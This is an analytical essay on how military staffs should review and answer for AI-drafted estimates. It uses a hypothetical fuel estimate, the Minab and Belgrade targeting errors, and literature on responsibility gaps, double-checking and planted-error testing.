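On February 28, 2026, an American missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran. At least 175 people died, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The public knows the military's preliminary findings only through anonymous sources. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at U.S. Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The American military was attacking an Iranian base next door that had once included the school building.

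The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list, and two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated data may have been responsible. The three accounts support one another, though they may share some sources.

It is less clear who verified the target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's July report on the bypassed warnings. It adds that the warnings called for old intelligence to be verified again and appeared in the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. CNN's three sources said that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency." The Pentagon had not released its findings by then. The reported findings do not establish that a language model caused the error.

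Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Old data alone would not prove this, because planners may have had no reason to doubt it. But if CNN's sources are right, the planners had been told to check it again, which makes the argument much stronger. Officials would then have been able to approve the Minab target without resolving a warning in its file, whereas the reviewers of the Belgrade target in 1999 had no such warning.

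### Signs of a nominal review

These cases suggest five signs that someone outside a review could look for. None of them requires knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

A reviewer who almost never sends anything back may not be reviewing. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error and a careful G-4 catches 80 percent of those errors. The G-4 should then return about 8 drafts in 100, and the chance of returning none out of 50 is only 1.5 percent. If just one draft in 100 contains a serious error, the same G-4 has a 67 percent chance of returning none out of 50. A low return rate is thus a less useful warning sign when the drafts are better. A reviewer can also avoid a low return rate by sending drafts back for minor punctuation errors, so only corrections that change a fact or a conclusion count as evidence of review.

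Time is easier to judge. Wong and Gerras mention officers who check a box to say that they have read an 1,800-word computer policy after only glancing at it. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take seven and a half minutes, so an approval after 30 seconds shows that the officer did not read it. A long interval proves much less, because the document may have been open on the screen while the officer did something else. Reading is also only the minimum, since a G-4 can read a two-page fuel estimate in four minutes without comparing any of its figures with the brigades' reports.

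Lack of access to the sources is the strongest of the five signs. A reviewer may be quick because they are an expert, or reject nothing because the drafter is excellent, but nobody can check a figure against a source they cannot see. The officials who approved the Belgrade target did not know how the CIA had located it, and the Safety Advisory Group could not trace the West Ham match. If a machine draft reaches the chief of staff without the fuel reports it relies on, the chief can judge whether it is clear and consistent but not whether it is true.

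Reviewers may also be relying on one another. Reviewers considered the Belgrade target at three CIA meetings and two military headquarters, but all of them depended on one officer's work with a map. An investigator can test for this by asking each reviewer which source they opened. If the captain trusted the model, the G-4 trusted the captain and the chief of staff trusted the G-4, then nobody checked the estimate, even though all three initialed it. Some reliance is unavoidable, though, because a chief of staff cannot redo every section's work.

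Finally, a reviewer may be unable to explain the conclusion. If someone at the CIA had asked how the officer found the building, the answer would have exposed the mistake, because the method was unsuitable for targeting. Guildford did explain the West Ham match, but the explanation was secondhand and wrong. It is therefore more useful to ask about something the reviewer must have seen personally, such as which brigade's report a figure came from. Struggling to answer does not prove negligence, since people forget details, especially in the middle of the night. But an officer who approved the fuel estimate an hour ago and has no idea what availability rate it uses probably did not review that part.

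### When review by exception is sound

The opposing view is that reviewing everything thoroughly wastes time that a staff does not have. Under review by exception, officers look closely only at certain items, such as those with unusual values or high risk, and let the rest through. A busy G-4 who does this will show several of the signs above, including quick approvals and few rejections, but may still be using their time well.

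Hamre's testimony gives the argument some support. American and allied forces struck more than 900 targets in Yugoslavia, and he knew of only one that planners had located in the wrong building, though he had not yet determined the cause of 14 other cases of unintended damage. He wanted better checks but warned that they had to be balanced against the need for efficient operations in wartime. He suggested stricter standards for office buildings in cities, which are hard to tell apart, than for large, distinctive structures such as oil refineries.

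As a hypothetical example, if an independent check of a location takes two hours, checking all 900 targets takes 1,800 hours. If 90 of them are office buildings in cities, checking only those takes 180 hours. The supply agency's headquarters would have been among the buildings checked.

The test for exceptions has to work even when the draft is wrong. The Belgrade reviewers had one such test, a search for protected sites near the target, but it found nothing because the databases listed the embassy at its old address. A test based on the type of building would have worked because it would not have depended on knowing where the embassy was.

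The G-4 could apply a similar rule to fuel by examining every estimate in which full-strength truck capacity exceeds the daily requirement by less than a third. At 75 percent availability, a truck company needs at least that margin to meet the requirement. The division in the fuel estimate needs 274,640 gallons a day, so its full-strength capacity would have to be about 366,000. The rule would therefore flag the draft with 300,000 gallons, even if nobody had noticed that the availability rate was missing. It would also flag some estimates that are correct but tight, and those deserve attention anyway. It would not catch an estimate that relies on a brigade's report of fuel it does not have.

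For low-stakes work, officers can check a random sample. Wong and Gerras recommend sampling or auditing for minor requirements, so that the Army can reserve an officer's signature for things that matter. If a headquarters fully checks 60 randomly chosen routine summaries and finds no serious errors, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 of the rest has one, which is good enough for meeting notes. It would have to check about 2,700 without finding a serious error to be as confident that fewer than one in 900 has one. Sampling therefore cannot rule out a rare disaster. If reviewers in 1999 had checked a random tenth of the targets, they would have had only a one-in-ten chance of picking the embassy.

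Review by exception is sound when the test that flags items for review does not depend on the draft being right, someone regularly checks a few of the items that passed, and a missed error would do little harm or be easy to reverse. The reviewer should also state in the approval what they checked. After ten minutes' work, a reviewer can honestly write, "I checked the fuel on hand and the margin." If the reviewer only signs the estimate, the commander may rely on it as if much more had been checked.

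An agent that rewrites the fuel estimate every hour would produce 72 versions during a three-day attack, and no G-4 could review them all properly. The section could have an officer examine any version in which the conclusion changes or the margin falls below a third. But neither test would catch an agent that misreads a brigade's report and goes on writing "fuel supports the attack," so someone would still have to compare a full version with the brigades' reports from time to time.

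## Who should answer for a machine-drafted estimate?

Suppose an attack stalls, and an inquiry finds that the fuel estimate assumed every truck would run. A model drafted the estimate, a captain forwarded it, the G-4 and the chief of staff let it through, and the commander acted on it. Writers on military AI disagree about who should answer for such a failure. Some name the officer who forwarded the draft, others the commander, and others the people who supplied the tool or set the deadline. A few philosophers think it would be unfair to blame anyone for some of the harm done through such machines.

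### The forwarding officer

The simplest view is that a language model is a tool, so an officer who forwards its text answers for it as if he or she had written it. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman calls autonomous weapons sophisticated tools that can cause moral consequences but deserve neither praise nor blame. In *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), Canter, a Pentagon planner, wants staffs to automate more of their work but dreads an agency that learns to say "the computer did it." *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under Australian defense policy, officials cannot transfer accountability to a technology.

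The best argument for this view is that an officer who forwards an estimate is vouching for what it says. When the captain sends up "fuel supports the attack," the chief of staff will rely on it, and cannot tell whether the captain, a sergeant or a model wrote it. Similarly, an officer who reports a rumor as fact is not excused because somebody else started it. Holding the officer accountable also gives one identifiable person a reason to look for the missing trucks before the estimate goes up.

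But adopting a sentence does not give the captain the knowledge to judge it. A captain with ten minutes and no access to the brigades' reports can sign a wrong estimate with no way of knowing it is wrong. Defenders can reply that the captain still controls what is claimed. The captain can add "nobody has checked the truck figures" in a few seconds, and then answers for a true statement about an unchecked estimate.

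This is a good reply, provided the chief of staff lets the warning stand. But it justifies holding the captain accountable only for what he or she told the chief, not for the whole failure. Canter himself writes that accountability depends on more than who wrote the prompt, and Schieman uses shared and command responsibility to identify who is to blame.

### The commander

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, holds the commander responsible. In Filler's example, the Navy relieves a captain of command after her ship has a negligent collision while she is asleep in her stateroom. By Filler's account, the Navy removes leaders who fail to build an organization that acts responsibly without constant supervision, though it does not punish leaders for every failure.

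On this reasoning, the division commander answers for letting a G-4 section of that size, with that tool and deadline, determine whether the division could attack. Filler compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fires on an unverified report. The Fort Polk captains, in their Modern War Institute article, also say that command responsibility "is not an administrative task," so a commander cannot delegate it to a machine.

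Filler also argues for starting at the top because senior leaders may claim that they lacked knowledge of a system or control over it, leaving their subordinates to be held accountable. Filler calls this a moral car wash. Ignorance is less useful as an excuse if the commander always has to answer.

The main objection is that this holds commanders responsible for things they could not control, such as an error not visible in the one line they were shown. Filler replies that a commander's responsibility shifts to the limits and permissions set beforehand, which here include the G-4 section's deadline. Using the tool is not necessarily a fault in itself. Filler thinks a commander who insists on a slower, less discriminating human process when a better one is available also accepts avoidable harm.

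The reply is strongest when the commander's choices contributed to the error. If the section had enough people and time, and the staff captain didn't check the draft, the commander still owes the corps commander an explanation but deserves little blame. Relieving the ship's captain who was asleep also doesn't clear whoever was negligent on the bridge.

### The people who fielded the tool and set the deadline

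*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British case study from a training tool made with the defence ministry's science laboratory, describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends decisions to commanders and frees up several staff posts. In the worst case, a commander orders a strike, acting on a recommendation based on flawed data about where civilians are, and many civilians die. The case study holds developers accountable for the system's accuracy and the organization accountable for training people and setting guidelines, but the commander remains "ultimately accountable."

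*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to integrators, the people who work between an AI system's developers and its users to fit it into an existing organization. When something goes wrong, people usually overlook them and blame a design fault or user error. In one of the paper's historical examples, the Japanese navy reused a codeword for Midway in 1942, which helped American codebreakers discover that it was the target of an attack. The paper argues that better integration would have taught the users to vary their codewords. It is about decisions to go to war, but a headquarters has integrators too. If one of them connects the model to the brigades' reports but not to the Army's planning factors, every fuel estimate in the division may leave out the availability rate.

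This is the best argument for sharing responsibility. A careful captain can catch the omission in one estimate, while an integrator can prevent it in all of them. Other people had similar power over the result. The chief of staff allowed ten minutes for the work, and whoever cut two posts from the G-4 section because the tool drafts so quickly also removed the people who would have checked it. (Whether the company that sold the model is legally liable is a separate question.)

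When six people share responsibility for an estimate, each can blame the other five, and none of them may feel responsible. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as AI systems become more autonomous, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and the outcome becomes harder to attribute to anyone.

That follows only if responsibility is a fixed amount that the six must divide. In the fuel case, each owes an explanation for a different act. The captain has to explain the check, the integrator the missing planning factors, and the chief of staff the ten minutes. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that many people are typically responsible for harm caused by AI, including engineers, testers and users, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many. An investigator who has just a week, for example, may talk only to the captain.

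### Could there be nobody to blame?

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if that person knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. A machine that keeps learning while in use undermines both conditions, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. In one example, an executive misses an important meeting because an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves him waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which its manufacturer could not have predicted.

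A human expert could check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. Matthias dismisses this solution in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He argues that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. A headquarters is different because it already has a G-4, who may want help with the writing. But a division that cuts its logistics staff because it has a model is closer to Matthias's case.

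In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and asks who could be tried for the crime. The programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot control a machine that makes its own decisions. The commander did not control the decision either. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, since armies owe it to the people they kill that someone can be held responsible.

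Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for each attack avoids the problem for now. But a version of the problem returns when the person approving relies on a machine for the facts, as a pilot does when a display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. A commander reading a machine-drafted fuel estimate is in much the same position. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends the worry to language models in military command and says armies need clearer accountability before they adopt these models.

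Several critics deny that the gap exists. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates one, and Filler attributes any gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who chose to activate a weapon had control, because nothing would have happened otherwise. But that control is not enough to establish blame, which also depends on what the person could have known about the risk. A driver who chooses to start a car is not to blame if brakes that seemed sound fail without warning.

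For the fuel estimate, the critics are mostly right. The availability rate was in the Army's own guidance, and several people could have looked it up. A responsibility gap is more plausible when an agent misreads a report just before the commander acts, in a way that no test had revealed. Even then, somebody decided to let it run unattended. If that person had tested it well and arranged sensible checks, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Armies have always had accidents like that, and Matthias allows for them too. He says that if a technician steering a Mars vehicle from Earth loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

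Having someone to blame does not close every responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes a lack of anyone to blame from a lack of anyone who can explain the decision, and from a lack of anyone aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. If the captain, the G-4 and the chief of staff each assume that one of the others has checked the trucks, all three can be blamed afterwards, but none of them will have prevented the error. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome such gaps. That may be true for some agonizing decisions, but not for counting trucks.

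### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who deserves only part of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had limited control over the failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

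One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have been cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident.

Elish's other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

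Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the Three Mile Island accident worse, but objects that the coverage neglected designers, managers and regulators. Her evidence is a few accidents and the reporting on them, so it shows how this kind of blame can arise but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry.

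Elish's idea seems a poor fit for staff officers. The Air France pilots had less than five minutes to act and could not opt out of the flight. A staff captain can hold the estimate back or send it with a warning, and so controls whether a bad number reaches the chief of staff unflagged. A staff captain who had a whole afternoon to check the estimate and never opened the planning guide has done the job badly.

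In practice, a captain's power to refuse a machine-drafted estimate may be of little use. Refusing ten minutes before the briefing leaves the commander without a fuel estimate, and a captain who does it twice may lose the post. The captain also needs a reason to doubt the estimate, and may not have one if the model has dropped the word "unconfirmed" from a brigade's figure and the captain cannot open the original report.

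Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits a captain who could neither check the draft nor get a warning accepted, if the inquiry stops at the captain. Some military inquiries go further, as the one into the Kunduz hospital attack did.

### A draft from a junior officer

From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025) describes a staff officer who spot-checks AI products "just like you would any junior staff officer's work" and makes some cosmetic edits. The comparison is right about the basic duty. A G-4 who adopts a draft is telling the chief of staff that there is enough fuel for the attack, whether a captain or a model wrote the draft. If the estimate is wrong, the tank crews may run short of fuel regardless of the drafter's rank or good intentions.

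Checking five lines of a machine draft that nobody else has read closely gives the G-4 less assurance than checking five lines of a captain's draft, because the captain has presumably thought about the other lines. The G-4 therefore has to check more of the machine draft to be equally confident in it.

Being able to question the drafter also matters. The G-4 can ask the captain where the 300,000 gallons came from and learn that the captain multiplied trucks by trailers and forgot about breakdowns. A model will answer too, but its answer may not describe how the figure got into the draft, so the G-4 has to check the sources.

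A captain also has a reputation to protect, which is a reason to check twice and admit doubts. The G-4 relies on this incentive, perhaps without noticing. Knowing a model's error rate could partly replace it. If tests showed that a model omitted planning factors less often than captains do, the G-4 could reasonably spend less time looking for omissions. Scale AI's test of mission-analysis briefs comes closest to such a comparison, but it included no human planners.

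Whether anyone can punish the drafter is central to Sparrow's argument, but it matters much less to the G-4's duty. The G-4 has to check a captain's draft even though the captain can be punished, because a reprimand afterwards does not fix a fuel shortage. The threat of punishment reduces the checking the G-4 needs to do only if it makes the captain more careful beforehand.

Teaching makes a difference over months. A captain who hears about the availability rate once will probably remember it, but a model may omit it again next week unless someone changes its instructions or gives it the planning factors. That one change could help every section that uses the tool. A model update can also make the G-4's experience with the tool out of date.

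The captain's learning also matters to the section, because captains who draft estimates now will later review other officers' drafts. Ringquist and Thompson (2026) make a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom through practice, and argue that commanders and staffs who repeatedly defer to AI may lose judgment even if its answers are better than their own.

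### Two officers and the same mistake

Blaming someone for a mistake is usually fair only if they knew or should have known the relevant facts, had some control over what happened, and had a reasonable chance to check. Suppose two officers forward machine drafts of the fuel estimate, and both drafts leave out the availability rate. One officer had a day and all the sources. The other had ten minutes, could not open the brigades' reports, and had orders from the chief of staff to use the tool.

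| Condition | A day and full sources | Ten minutes and an order |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Should have known the rate and could have looked it up | Should have known the rate from training, but could not tell whether the brigades' figures were right |
| Control | Could correct the draft or write a new one | Had to use the tool, but could add a warning |
| Opportunity to check | Ample | Enough for one or two figures |

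The officer who had a day to check the estimate meets all three conditions. Not knowing that the rate was missing is no defense, because the officer would have known if they had looked.

The officer with ten minutes has a partial excuse. The 300,000-gallon figure leaves no room for a single breakdown, and a trained logistics officer might notice that in less than a minute. If the mistake had been a figure miscopied from a brigade's report, the officer could not have found it. The chief of staff's order to use the tool still left the officer some control, because it did not forbid a warning.

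An officer who has only ten minutes to check a machine-drafted estimate can still tell the chief of staff what was left unchecked, by writing "I have not checked this against the brigades' reports." If the chief deletes that warning, the chief is to blame for doing so. If the commander reads it and attacks anyway, the commander has knowingly accepted the risk. An officer who had ten minutes and gave no warning deserves some blame, but less than one who had a day to check the estimate and didn't use it.

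Both officers still have to explain what happened. Kiener separates this duty from blame with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver still owes the family an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. He may need to say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control, and he escapes blame if he can show that he took proper care.

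Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognize this as a form of moral responsibility, and that the argument for it is inconclusive. An army can leave that dispute open, because explaining one's work to a superior is already part of a staff officer's job. The captain, the commander and the integrator can therefore all owe explanations for the same failed attack, even if only one of them, or none, deserves blame.

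Having to explain an error is different from being at fault for it. If investigators treat the two as the same, an officer who had only ten minutes to check an estimate takes blame that belongs partly to the chief of staff. Investigators may also assume that a blameless officer has nothing to explain, and so may never hear about the ten minutes or the decision to cut the posts of the people who used to do the checking.

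## What would keep a staff officer's answerability real?

An officer with ten minutes to check a fuel estimate can do little more than warn the chief of staff. Officers and researchers have proposed arrangements that would give such an officer a better chance to check the estimate. Almost nobody has tested them in a headquarters, so much of the evidence comes from hospitals, clinical trials and airports.

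### Thinking before prompting

Canter wants action officers, who write and coordinate papers in the Pentagon, to frame a problem themselves by working out who, what, when, where and why before they use a model to go deeper. Canter fears that a staff will be unable to explain its conclusions if it automates too much of its analysis.

In a G-4 section, the captain would spend five minutes listing what the fuel supply depends on before opening the machine draft. The list would include how many trucks are running, how much each carries, how many trips each makes and how fast the brigades burn fuel. If the draft ignores breakdowns, the line about running trucks will have no match in it. Comparing the two helps the captain catch omissions, which are easy to miss when reading a finished page.

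The experiments in which people answered before seeing a machine's advice give this proposal some support, but the Army War College wargame gives reason for caution. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team had been advised not to use the model at the outset. Once the rules allowed it, the players immediately asked the model for a solution and then built on the flawed plan it produced. Making people wait evidently doesn't ensure that they think first, so the chief of staff would have to ask to see the captain's list.

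Wilcox and Metcalf also advise officers to stop using the model whenever they start to lose their understanding of the plan. That is sensible, but an officer who has stopped understanding a plan may not notice.

### Named validators and a single version

In their Modern War Institute article, the Fort Polk captains want every brigade to name validators for each class of product before it adopts the tools. They also want a "single source of truth" and a version-control process. In their view, a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that doesn't use it.

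A division's standing procedures might name the G-4 as the validator for fuel estimates. Nobody could put a fuel figure on a slide or in an order until the G-4 had released that version. If a major deleted the words "if every truck runs," the edited estimate would be a new version and go back to the G-4. An agent's overnight update would remain a proposal until someone released it. This would settle who answers for the major's edit and the agent's figure, which the current rules leave unclear.

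The G-4 can't be on duty around the clock, so each class of product needs at least two validators. They could become a bottleneck, especially if every minor correction needs a new release. A division could require a new release only for changes in figures, conditions and conclusions.

The evidence comes from one rotation in which section chiefs caught errors, and the captains did not compare their brigade with one that lacked named validators. Naming a validator also does not give that person time to check anything.

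### The few statements that decide the attack

Checking all 200 statements in the invented logistics estimate would take ten hours. The G-4 could instead check only the statements that might reverse the recommendation. To find them, the G-4 works out how wrong each figure would have to be before "fuel supports the attack" became false. The flawed draft, with its 300,000 gallons of daily lift and 274,640 gallons of daily need, gives these results:

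| Statement in the draft | The conclusion fails if | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 trucks run | Six or more are out of service | Truck company's maintenance report |
| Each truck carries 5,000 gallons | The average load is below about 4,580 gallons | Truck company's equipment records |
| Each truck makes one trip a day | Six or more trips fail | Route plan and travel times |
| The brigades need 274,640 gallons a day | They need over 9 percent more | Planned pace of the attack |

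At three minutes a statement, these checks take 12 minutes. The first would expose the error immediately, because the Army's planning factor implies that 15 trucks are out of service. The last should lead the officer to ask about helicopters, which the draft leaves out. If the helicopters and other units outside the brigades need more than about 25,000 gallons a day, the conclusion is wrong even if every truck is running.

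Clinical trials offer some evidence for checking selectively. Monitors traditionally visited hospitals to compare trial data with patients' records. *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits* examined a cheaper method that concentrates on the greatest risks. Both the visits and the cheaper method could have detected all 53 errors in the critical data, while a data manager's review could have detected only 19. These are the errors each method could find in principle, and a tired monitor might find fewer. In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, checking data against the original records was slow and expensive and did not change the main conclusions, although it found extra scans that affected a secondary result.

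By contrast, *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that those that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-check did not differ significantly from units that checked every drug, so selective checking probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Units that had noticed many errors may have introduced selective checks in response.

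### A separate answer on the critical points

A second officer could work out the answers on the one or two most important points before opening the draft. Recalculating the truck company's daily lift takes five minutes and shows that the draft's figure of 300,000 gallons needs explaining. But this check requires a second officer who knows about fuel, and the section may have only one officer awake at the time.

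Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain drugs, but the second check can easily lose its independence. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed research in which nurses completed more than 90 percent of required double-checks, but only about 1 percent of the checks were independent. In most, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, and these "primed" checks brought no significant benefit.

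*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

These results are a good reason not to have a second officer just read the captain's estimate and agree, but they don't prove that independent checks work. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only three good studies of double-checking, one of which linked it to fewer errors. A separate fuel calculation takes little enough work to be worth trying anyway, but a second complete estimate would be hard to justify on this evidence.

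### Explaining the estimate with the text closed

Wilcox and Metcalf remind planners that a person, not the machine, will brief the plan and answer for its consequences. A chief of staff could therefore ask the captain to explain the fuel conclusion without looking at the text. The captain can try the same test alone before forwarding the estimate.

Questioning every section would take too long, so the chief could choose two at random before each briefing and question each for five minutes. If the sections know about the practice in advance but not which of them will be chosen, they all have a reason to prepare. Research on accountability supports giving notice and using a well-informed questioner, though nobody has tried this with machine-drafted estimates.

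A captain could also rehearse with the model, as the executive officer at Fort Polk did before a staff meeting. That is fine if the captain learns the answers by opening the brigades' reports. A captain who answers confidently may still be wrong, so the chief should use the answers only to decide which estimates to recheck.

Officers would need practice at judging machine-drafted estimates independently. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) proposes planning exercises with mandatory pauses for reflection to counter automation bias and strengthen independent judgment, but does not measure their effect.

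### Marking the machine's passages

Existing disclosure rules mostly apply to whole documents. A headquarters could go further and shade each machine-written passage, so that the commander knows which sentences no officer composed. Software could easily add the shading, but keeping it accurate would get harder as officers edited the text.

The shading could also mislead. At Fort Polk, it would have covered most of an order even though the officers had made the plan themselves. A captain who retyped a model's conclusion about fuel would produce a page with no shading.

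Knowing which statements nobody has checked would help the commander more than knowing who or what wrote them. If two unchecked figures are shaded on a slide, the commander can easily ask about them.

### Planted errors

None of these arrangements shows whether a reviewer finds mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require this software, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many of these images. The practice may work less well when the images look unrealistic.

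Planted targets may also improve detection. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is a worry for headquarters because better models will make errors rarer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the experimenters mixed in extra displays that always contained one and gave feedback afterwards. Later experiments suggested that the benefit depends on a close match between planted and real targets.

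Reading an estimate is a different task from finding a letter, but the result suggests that planted errors should be the kind models really make. A misspelled depot name would mostly train officers to notice spelling. A missing planning factor, or an unconfirmed report stated as fact, would be more useful.

Hospitals have used planted hazards to find particular weaknesses. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff identified or avoided a median of six of eight hazards, but only 55 percent noticed a documented allergy. They also performed a median of one of seven double-check steps. A division could plant errors in estimates in the same way and might learn, for example, that its G-4 section catches wrong totals but overlooks missing assumptions.

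An instructor could plant one error a week during training and reveal it before the estimate left the section. Someone has to write plausible errors, and measuring the catch rate reliably takes a long time. If a section finds 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate is 44 to 97 percent. Finding 40 of 50 narrows the interval to 66 to 90 percent, but planting that many takes about a year. A division should probably not plant errors in combat, because one left in by mistake could leave a brigade without fuel.

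### Quality-assurance staff

Canter also proposes dedicated AI quality-assurance personnel, who would check that changes suggested by automated tools fit their context. In a division, they would be most useful for catching recurring mistakes. A G-4 who sees one estimate without an availability rate may take the omission for a slip, but someone who samples estimates every week could discover that the tool leaves out planning factors whenever nobody supplies them. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, clinical-trial monitors feared that limited site visits would miss this kind of systematic error.

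These specialists could also test each tool before officers rely on it. Nichols argues for qualifying AI agents task by task because their abilities are uneven. In test results from the evaluation group METR, one Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. So a tool that reliably extracts fuel figures might still be poor at deciding what they imply.

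A headquarters that works around the clock would need at least two such specialists, and they may be hard to find, given the vacancies that Oliverio reported in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI. The G-4 may also assume that the specialist has checked the fuel figures. The specialist should answer for how well the tool performed in tests, and the G-4 for the estimate.

### Can fewer officers review more?

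Richards and Arrington would remove people, while Canter would add them. They want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while leaving most of the part that coordinates it and answers for it. Most of the cuts would fall on work such as combining intelligence and maintaining running estimates. A smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and is harder for an enemy to detect. But Richards and Arrington warn that it still needs some redundancy to survive a broken network link or the loss of a section chief.

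In a G-4 section, producing an estimate is hard to separate from answering for it. The captain who works on the fuel estimate is often best placed to notice that it leaves out breakdowns. If the division classifies the captain's post as production and cuts it, the section also loses a reviewer.

Benjamin Jensen, a professor at Marine Corps University, makes the case for much smaller staffs. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), he and Strohmeyer compare three designs in which a small staff directs AI agents. They prefer the one in which the agents continually revise plans using feedback from officers and other agents.

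Their research included three workshops with experienced officers, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored each design against three possible Chinese campaigns. No real staff worked under any of the designs, so the claim that smaller staffs produce more workable options faster is untested. That claim is also about producing options, not catching errors. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the company behind the Donovan planning tool.

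Jensen and Strohmeyer expect officers to audit the agents' recommendations, but acknowledge that expert reviewers could slow the flow of data. They also warn that their preferred design could overwhelm its small staff with information.

Suppose six officers each have an hour to check a draft of 200 statements, and each statement takes three minutes. Together they can check 120 statements, or 60 percent. If the headquarters cuts the section to three officers and the model produces two such drafts, they can check 60 of 400 statements in the same hour, or 15 percent. To check 60 percent, each officer would need four hours.

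Those hours could come from the drafting that officers no longer do. But in an essay republished by Asia Times, Jensen expects officers to spend the saved time on "what if" questions and on studying how a plan is likely to unfold. He also expects small teams to manage several planning groups at once, which would give fewer people more to check. A smaller staff could still cope if it checked only the decisive statements and if each figure had a link to its source. Without such changes, fewer officers probably could not review more output as carefully.

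Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganize staffs around AI agents. Their doubts about the models' abilities come partly from tests of older systems, but their worry about officers who stop thinking applies to newer ones too.

A trial would help settle what keeps a staff officer's answerability real. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to designate one headquarters as a testbed for new staff designs, and Jensen and Strohmeyer call for years of experiments with outside evaluation. The testbed should give the old and new staffs drafts with the same planted errors, then cut the network halfway through. It should measure both how fast each staff produces its plans and whether anyone can answer for them.

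### A certificate for the fuel estimate

Several of these ideas could fit on half a page attached to the estimate. In this invented example, the captain has corrected the truck-availability rate. One armored brigade reports 200,000 gallons on hand but marks the figure "unconfirmed."

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Fuel estimate, version 4, released at 0230 |
| Conclusion | Fuel supports three days of attack only if 1st Brigade has the 200,000 gallons it reported |
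| Checked | 60 trucks, against the truck company's 0100 report; 75 percent availability and average consumption, against Army planning data; sums reworked without the draft |
| Not checked | 1st Brigade's fuel on hand; fuel for helicopters and other units outside the brigades |
| Use of a model | Wrote the text; the captain changed daily lift from 300,000 to 225,000 gallons |
| Reviewer | G-4 captain, 20 minutes |
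| Remaining risk | For the commander to accept or reject: name, time and decision |

Over three days, the trucks fall 148,920 gallons short. The brigade's 200,000 gallons would cover that, with about 51,000 left for everyone the estimate omits. The attack therefore depends on those 200,000 gallons, which nobody has confirmed. A commander would not learn this from "fuel supports the attack at moderate risk," but could learn it from the certificate and have someone call the brigade.

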